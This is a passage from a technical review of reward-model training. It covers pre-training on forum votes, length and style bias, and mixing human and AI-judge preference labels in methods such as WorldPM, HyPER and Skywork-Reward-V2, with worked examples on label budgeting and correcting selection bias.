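To the researchers' surprise, converting each forum comparison of A over B into two simpler ones prepared the model better than learning the rankings directly. In the first, A with the label "good" beats A with the label "bad", and in the second, B with the label "bad" beats B with the label "good". This raised average accuracy by about 5 points after fine-tuning on 500 comparisons and about 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000. Their explanation is that a model that has learned a detailed ranking must partly unlearn it when the new data rank things differently.

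They checked this with an artificial task. They gave 676 symbols a random ranking, scrambled it with 10, 40, 160 or 640 swaps, pre-trained a model on each scrambled version and fine-tuned it on the original. The more scrambled the pre-training ranking was, the more comparisons the model needed to learn the original. With 640 swaps, it learned more slowly than a model with no pre-training. So pre-training on a sufficiently misleading proxy can do harm even when the model is fine-tuned on human labels afterwards.

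Pre-training on the preference loss alone helped when there were very few comparisons for fine-tuning, but with more comparisons it did worse than no pre-training. Adding a loss for imitating the better text fixed this. Askell and colleagues suspect that models pre-trained on the preference loss alone learn shortcuts, such as judging text by its length.

### Turning votes into comparisons

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues took a forum post as a prompt and sampled two replies with different scores. A reply's score was its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the person who asked had accepted it. Most posts have only one reply, so they produced no pair.

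Models trained on pairs only one or two votes apart matched the choices of Arena visitors 63.1% of the time, about as often as models trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart (62.5%).

The choice of forum mattered more. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites.

| Training data | Agreement with Arena visitors | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 84.4% |
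| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange's mathematics forum only | 62.9% | 83.3% |

RewardBench is a set of comparisons on chat, reasoning and safety. Models trained only on votes on mathematics answers predicted general chat preferences as well as models trained on votes from all of Stack Exchange, which suggests that the voters were rewarding qualities that matter in many subjects.

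Wang and colleagues also tried removing pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench score to 85.4% but the Stack Exchange model's only to 84.9%. Models trained only on the rejected pairs learned nearly the opposite preferences, agreeing with Arena visitors about 38% of the time. The researchers conclude that apparent contradictions in the votes reflect genuine preferences, not noise. The test can't establish that, because if the votes were accurate except for random flips, the filter would mostly reject the flipped pairs, and a model trained on them would also learn the reverse.

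### What improved with scale

The main runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and made one pass through the 15 million pairs. Wang and colleagues followed the loss on three groups of tests:

| Type of test | Example | Effect of more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a well-written answer that is off-topic or contains a planted error | Steady improvement at every model size |
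| Objective | Choosing the correct solution to a maths or coding problem | Improvement on all six tests at 72B, on some at 7B and on none at 1.5B |
| Subjective | Predicting the choices of Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4 | An early plateau or a rising loss at every size |

The subjective tests are the most relevant to learning a particular group's preferences. Training on more votes made the model better at recognising errors, which most people dislike, but not at predicting which of two acceptable answers a given group would choose.

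The models learned to handle harmful requests, but late in training they became worse at judging responses to harmless requests that only look dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

### The style explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style, which they measure by length and by formatting such as lists, headers and bold text. Early in training, the model chose correctly on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer reply, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Over millions of pairs, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose slowly. The model first learned that longer replies are usually better, and later learned the exceptions. Length still influenced its choices more than it influenced the votes.

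As this bias shrank, the model agreed less with judges who like long answers. The researchers tested this by fitting a correction for style to the model's scores. The correction made a growing difference on labels from Arena visitors and GPT-4 but almost none on those from trained annotators. In another test, WorldPM picked the best of 256 answers and an AI judge evaluated the choice. When the judge was instructed to look for conciseness, results kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. With a judge that tended to favour long answers, the 72B model did best after only 600,000.

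The forum votes appear less biased towards length than some of the labels researchers use as ground truth. This is a fault only if the developer wants to reproduce Arena visitors' taste for long answers. Even after the correction for style, more votes did not improve the subjective scores, so style can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Gains after fine-tuning

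The researchers then fine-tuned WorldPM on three preference datasets and compared it with the same Qwen model fine-tuned without the votes. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 comparisons from trained annotators, UltraFeedback has about 100,000 labelled by AI, and the RLHFlow collection has about 800,000. The table gives the accuracy of the 72B model without and then with WorldPM, after the correction for style.

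| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors' choices | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Correct maths solutions | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Flawed but attractive answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The votes helped most when fine-tuning data were scarce. On the first three tests, WorldPM fine-tuned on 7,000 human comparisons beat the ordinary model fine-tuned on 100,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The gain in predicting Arena visitors' preferences was only about two points, much smaller than the gain in mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that caution learned from the votes may explain the weak safety results. If so, a tendency learned from the proxy data survived fine-tuning.

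Fine-tuning can also weaken useful abilities. WorldPM identified factual errors planted in chat answers about 90% of the time before fine-tuning, but only 82.2% of the time after training on HelpSteer2, barely above the 81.0% of the model that was never trained on the votes. The dataset's 7,000 comparisons, in batches of 128, gave about 55 updates per pass. The researchers trained for at least two passes and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. A small dataset can evidently erase part of what a model learned from 15 million pairs while leaving other parts, such as the gains in mathematics, largely in place.

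Alibaba also used WorldPM in its own reinforcement learning. The policy trained with a reward model that started from WorldPM scored 64.5 on coding and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 when the reward model was trained only on the company's preference data. These internal tests follow the method of Arena Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, so they do not directly measure users' preferences.

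### Was it the sequence or the votes?

Wang and colleagues' experiments show that training on the votes before the human comparisons is better than leaving the votes out. They did not train a model on both together, so the experiments don't show whether training in sequence is better than pooling. Cohere also did not report this comparison for Command A's two-stage reward model.

Training on the votes first and then on HelpSteer2 may raise agreement with Arena visitors by about a point over naive pooling. In a pool with 15 million votes, HelpSteer2's 7,000 comparisons would make up less than 0.05% of the data, so weighting by count would give almost the same model as the votes alone. The 7B model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs agreed with Arena visitors 62.8% of the time. Fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 gave 62.1% without WorldPM and 63.8% with it, before any correction for style. The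 estimate is rough because these figures come from separate experiments with different numbers of votes. A pool that gave the human comparisons a large fixed share might close the gap.

Some of the benefit may not come from the preferences in the votes. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* reports steady gains on RewardBench from comparisons built without human labels, using the beginnings and endings of web documents. *GRAM* (2025) also starts without preference labels. It trains a model to write two responses to each prompt, then fine-tunes it on labelled preferences. However, Askell and colleagues found that pre-training a model only to imitate the better forum text worked about as well as no pre-training, which suggests that the comparisons themselves matter.

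Tamine and colleagues' experiments on training order also do not settle whether training in sequence beats pooling. All their sources were parts of UltraFeedback, which differ in their prompts but not in whose preferences they record, so the results provide little evidence about cases where forum votes and human comparisons conflict.

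## Choosing which comparisons humans label in HyPER and Skywork-Reward-V2

The methods so far start from the human comparisons a developer already has. A developer who can still commission labels can instead have people label the comparisons an AI judge is likely to get wrong and let the judge label the rest.

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 comparisons. Its labels differ from people's on 40% of 1,000 doubtful comparisons and on 5% of the other 9,000, so 850 of its labels are wrong. If people relabel 1,000 comparisons chosen at random, they correct about 85 labels. If they relabel the 1,000 doubtful ones, they correct 400. But it is hard to tell which comparisons are doubtful before people have labelled them.

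### How HyPER chooses a mix

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built HyPER, a router that selects which comparisons humans label. To learn where human labels help, they first collected MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, each labeled by both people and GPT-4. The prompts came from public collections, and the human labels came from crowdworkers on Prolific.

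Every comparison had both a human label and a GPT-4 label, so the researchers could build any mix of the two. They trained reward models on such mixes, scored each model on RewardBench, and fitted a quadratic regression that predicts the score from the make-up of the mix. Miranda (2024) explains in *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post about the work, that the regression's inputs are counts. One input might be the number of human-labelled comparisons with long prompts, and another the number with two very similar answers. The quadratic terms allow the benefit of each extra human label to shrink as similar ones accumulate.

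HyPER routes a dataset by simulating many ways of dividing it between people and the AI judge, predicting the score of each, and picking the one with the highest predicted score. Because it predicts the scores, the developer doesn't have to train a reward model for every candidate division.

The chosen mix beat either source alone by 7% to 13% on RewardBench, and the advantage held for other datasets and base models. On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels beat the fully human-labelled dataset. The gain was 2% to 3% on other benchmarks, where the reward model had to pick the best of several answers.

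Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels, and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the AI judge. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to which comparisons people should label, because a human label is useful only if the person judges the comparison better than the AI does.

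### What RewardBench measures

On MultiPref, replacing 63% of the crowdworkers' labels with GPT-4's raised the RewardBench score. If the crowdworkers' labels were the ground truth, this could only have added errors. So either the crowdworkers made mistakes that GPT-4 avoided, or RewardBench measures something other than these people's preferences, and probably both.

RewardBench consists of 2,985 comparisons from 23 sources. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's creators built the pairs semi-automatically and then validated them by hand. A reward model scores high by picking the answers they consider correct, which may differ from those a particular group of people would choose.

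A reward model that scores higher on RewardBench can be worse at predicting human votes. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of dozens of public preference datasets. The one trained on about 100,000 Arena comparisons was the best at predicting other Arena votes, with 69.4% accuracy, but it scored only 74.5 on RewardBench. The one trained on Magpie-Air, a set of AI-generated comparisons, scored 87.8 on RewardBench but predicted 61.7% of the votes. A router that maximises the RewardBench score could therefore discard many of the Arena votes, even if the developer's goal was to please Arena visitors.

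This is a problem with the choice of benchmark, since HyPER can use any evaluation metric. A developer could instead use held-out comparisons from the target group, and the router would search for the mix that best predicts those people's choices. The published gains give little evidence of how well that would work.

### Human labels as a guide for AI judges

Liu and colleagues worked on a much larger scale and used human labels mainly to steer AI judges. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources into a dataset called SynPref-40M. More than 99% of the comparisons contain AI-written prompts or answers. They started from a version of the 80,000-comparison Skywork collection that the ABC-Align experiments used.

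The first stage covered fewer than a million comparisons in eight rounds. People supplied "gold" labels and AI judges supplied "silver" ones. Each round had four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. Search the unverified pool for comparisons similar to the gold ones that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Give each of these comparisons to several AI judges, along with up to eight similar comparisons that people have already labelled, and combine the verdicts.
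4. Add the new human and AI labels to their respective sets.

The number of comparisons retrieved in step 2 depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human label. If p is 0.5 or less, the search returns eight similar comparisons. Otherwise it returns 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four when p = 0.6 and one when p = 0.9.

AI judges, rather than people, label the comparisons from the reward model's weak spots. The human annotators gave priority to objective and uncontroversial comparisons, because many of the others were too ambiguous to label. Their labels are used to find where the reward model fails and to guide the judges on similar cases, but the judges do most of the labelling.

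Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents each. At that pace, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 annotations in total, although the paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000 fully verified comparisons.

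The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers kept an existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it, and otherwise let the AI judges decide, again with human-labelled examples. They also trained a "gold reward model" on human-verified comparisons only, and kept labels that agreed with this model and with either the judges or the best reward model. About 5 million comparisons passed this check. In total, they kept 26 million of the 40 million comparisons.

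When people checked samples from the second stage, they agreed with the two reward models on 86% of the labels the models had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed. The gold reward model alone reached 84% and 88%, so most of the filter's accuracy came from the model trained only on human-verified labels. Two of the team's older reward models, used together as a filter, reached 71% and 60%.

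### Curation compared with quantity

More data helped little without curation. In tests on an earlier version of the collection, with 16 million comparisons, adding 12 million uncurated ones to the starting data did not improve on the initial reward model. Training on 290,000 curated comparisons, or 1.8% of the collection, let a model with 8 billion parameters beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion. Pooling the public datasets also gave a slightly lower average score (68.9) than the best single dataset (69.4). In early trials, Liu and colleagues noticed that mixing comparisons with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as formatting, but they did not study this closely.

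These results might only show that filtering helps, whether or not humans guide it. To isolate the human contribution, the researchers repeated the first stage with AI judges and a reward model but no human guidance. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Training data | Start | After round 4 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
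| Filtered without human guidance, rejected labels reversed and added | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed and added | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

By round eight, human guidance added 4.8 points, or 8.5 when the researchers also reversed the rejected labels and trained on them. Reversing labels added 4 points with human guidance but almost nothing without it. This makes sense because a reversed label helps only if the filter correctly rejected the original.

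A smaller experiment on the first round supports the same conclusion. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points, less than direct human labelling, but this method is much cheaper to extend to millions of comparisons.

However, much of the human contribution depended on AI help. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the subsets used in the test already differed by up to 0.6 points. Adding AI-written notes on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol with search and AI assistants raised it to 3.2.

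AI systems therefore helped produce the gold labels. That is fine for checking facts or running code, where a tool can show that an answer is wrong. On matters of taste, an annotator who consults an AI assistant may adopt its preferences, and a judge with the same bias would then look more accurate than it is. AI judges that saw similar human-labelled examples matched the gold labels on 93% of objective comparisons and 84% of subjective ones, while people working without AI tools matched them on 81% and 76%. This gap does not show that the judges understand people better than other people do, because AI tools influenced the labels.

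Arena votes provide a more independent test. An 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model correctly predicted 62.2% of them when trained on the older Skywork data and 77.3% when trained on the 26 million curated comparisons. Its RewardBench score rose much less, from 93.1 to 96.4. The Arena result is strong evidence that the new dataset improved agreement with people outside the annotation team. But the new dataset was also more than 300 times as large, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from human guidance.

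### Dividing a budget between kinds of label

Liu and colleagues also offer advice on budgeting, using the example of a developer with $50,000. In the example, a label costs 50 cents from a person, 5 cents from a guided AI judge and 1 cent from automatic filtering. They suggest buying 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided AI labels, then filtering several million more comparisons. But the human and guided AI labels would use up the whole budget, and every million filtered comparisons would add $10,000. The prices are useful for planning, but the example doesn't show how to find the best split among the three.

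In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for a related problem. A content moderator has two free AI risk assessments of each post. For a price of 1, the moderator can quickly check which assessment is closer to the truth. For a higher price ρ, the moderator can investigate fully and find the exact answer, which also shows which assessment is closer. The goal is to estimate some quantity, such as an average or a regression coefficient, as precisely as possible.

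When the developer chooses posts at random, the best plan includes quick checks whenever

ρ > (information gained from a full investigation) / (information gained from a quick check)

A label's information here means how much variation relevant to the estimate it explains beyond what the AI assessments explain. If a full investigation adds 10 units and a quick check adds 4, quick checks are worth buying once an investigation costs more than 2.5 times as much as a quick check. However cheap quick checks are, they cannot replace investigations altogether, because the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of investigations falls to zero, provided investigations contain information that quick checks lack.

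Dong and colleagues tested their method on 5,512 online requests, estimating how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". Their confidence intervals were shorter than those from buying only exact labels, and contained the correct value about 90% of the time, as intended. The intervals were even shorter when the choice of label depended on each request's features. The researchers calculated the quick checks from the exact human scores, so the checks contained no errors of their own.

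A developer choosing between expert comparisons and cheaper non-expert ones faces a similar trade-off. But the rule assumes that the exact answer fully determines the cheap label. A non-expert may prefer the longer answer regardless of which answer the expert prefers, so the developer would first have to measure that bias.

### Predicting where the AI labels are wrong

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, tested a more direct way of finding doubtful comparisons. A small language model predicts which answer a given person would choose, and three larger models make their own predictions. Let p be the small model's probability for the first answer and q the average of the larger models'. The expected squared error of the small model's label is then

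q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This calculation treats q, the larger models' probability, as the true probability. If the small model gives the long answer 70% and the larger models give it 40%, the expected squared error is 0.33. If they all give it 70%, the error is 0.21. People label the comparisons with the largest expected error, with extra weight for anyone whose preferences the current labels represent poorly. The other comparisons keep the small model's probabilities as labels.

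With 20% of the labels coming from the target source, this method achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought. Choosing the same number at random achieved roughly 36% to 43%, judging by the reported scores. However, the full improvement was less than 2 points on a 100-point scale. With a larger Llama model, it was more than 6 points, and the method achieved only 28% to 33% of it. The preferences also came from simulated characters rather than people, so they may have been easier for other language models to predict.

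Ding and colleagues then used the human labels, which had replaced the most doubtful AI labels, to refine the AI labels that remained. This cut the error in the remaining labels by 11% to 12%, but average performance after DPO training changed by less than 0.1 points in every test. The tenth of characters whose preferences the model predicted worst gained 0.25 to 0.58 points.

This is weak evidence against residual correction. The refinement could include a residual term, but automatic tuning set that term's strength to zero in all eight conditions, so the refinement only smoothed the probabilities. One possible reason is that the human labels covered the comparisons where the small model was expected to be most wrong, so its errors there poorly predicted its errors elsewhere.

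### What selection does to a later correction

In the example of 10,000 comparisons, suppose all the judge's errors favour the longer answer and people label only the 1,000 doubtful comparisons. The measured bias is 40 points, but the average bias over all 10,000 is 8.5, so residual correction would subtract 31.5 points too much.

Survey statisticians correct for unequal selection by weighting each response by one over its probability of selection, and Dong and colleagues do the same. This requires every comparison to have some chance of selection, but 9,000 here had none, so weighting cannot recover the judge's bias on those.

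Suppose people instead label a random 820 of the doubtful comparisons and a random 180 of the others. The selection probabilities are 82% and 2%, which give weights of about 1.2 and 50. The unweighted estimate of the bias would be 33.7 points, and the weighted estimate would be 8.5 on average. People would still correct about 337 wrong labels.

The estimate is noisier, however, because the 180 comparisons carry 90% of the weight. The estimated bias is typically off by 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 comparisons chosen entirely at random. The best sample for replacing wrong labels therefore measures the judge's average bias less precisely than a random sample does. Clipping the weights as tightly as in the DB-DPO experiments would push the estimate back up to about 31 points.

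Weighting also fails if selection depends on something the developer didn't record. In the Skywork project, annotators discarded comparisons when they could not tell which answer was better. A judge's bias toward length or formatting could easily decide such comparisons, but the gold labels don't include them. A developer can avoid this gap by recording these comparisons as ties.

When labeling is repeated in rounds, each round's selection depends on labels from earlier rounds. The developer has to record the selection probabilities during each round, because the model that produced them will soon change. As with any residual correction, the developer also can't use labels that have trained or guided the judge to measure its bias.

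A simpler approach is to set aside a random sample before routing begins, have people label all of it, and use it only to measure the judge's bias. If the developer used 500 of the 1,000 labels this way, the estimated bias would typically be off by 1.2 points. The other 500 could still go to the doubtful comparisons.
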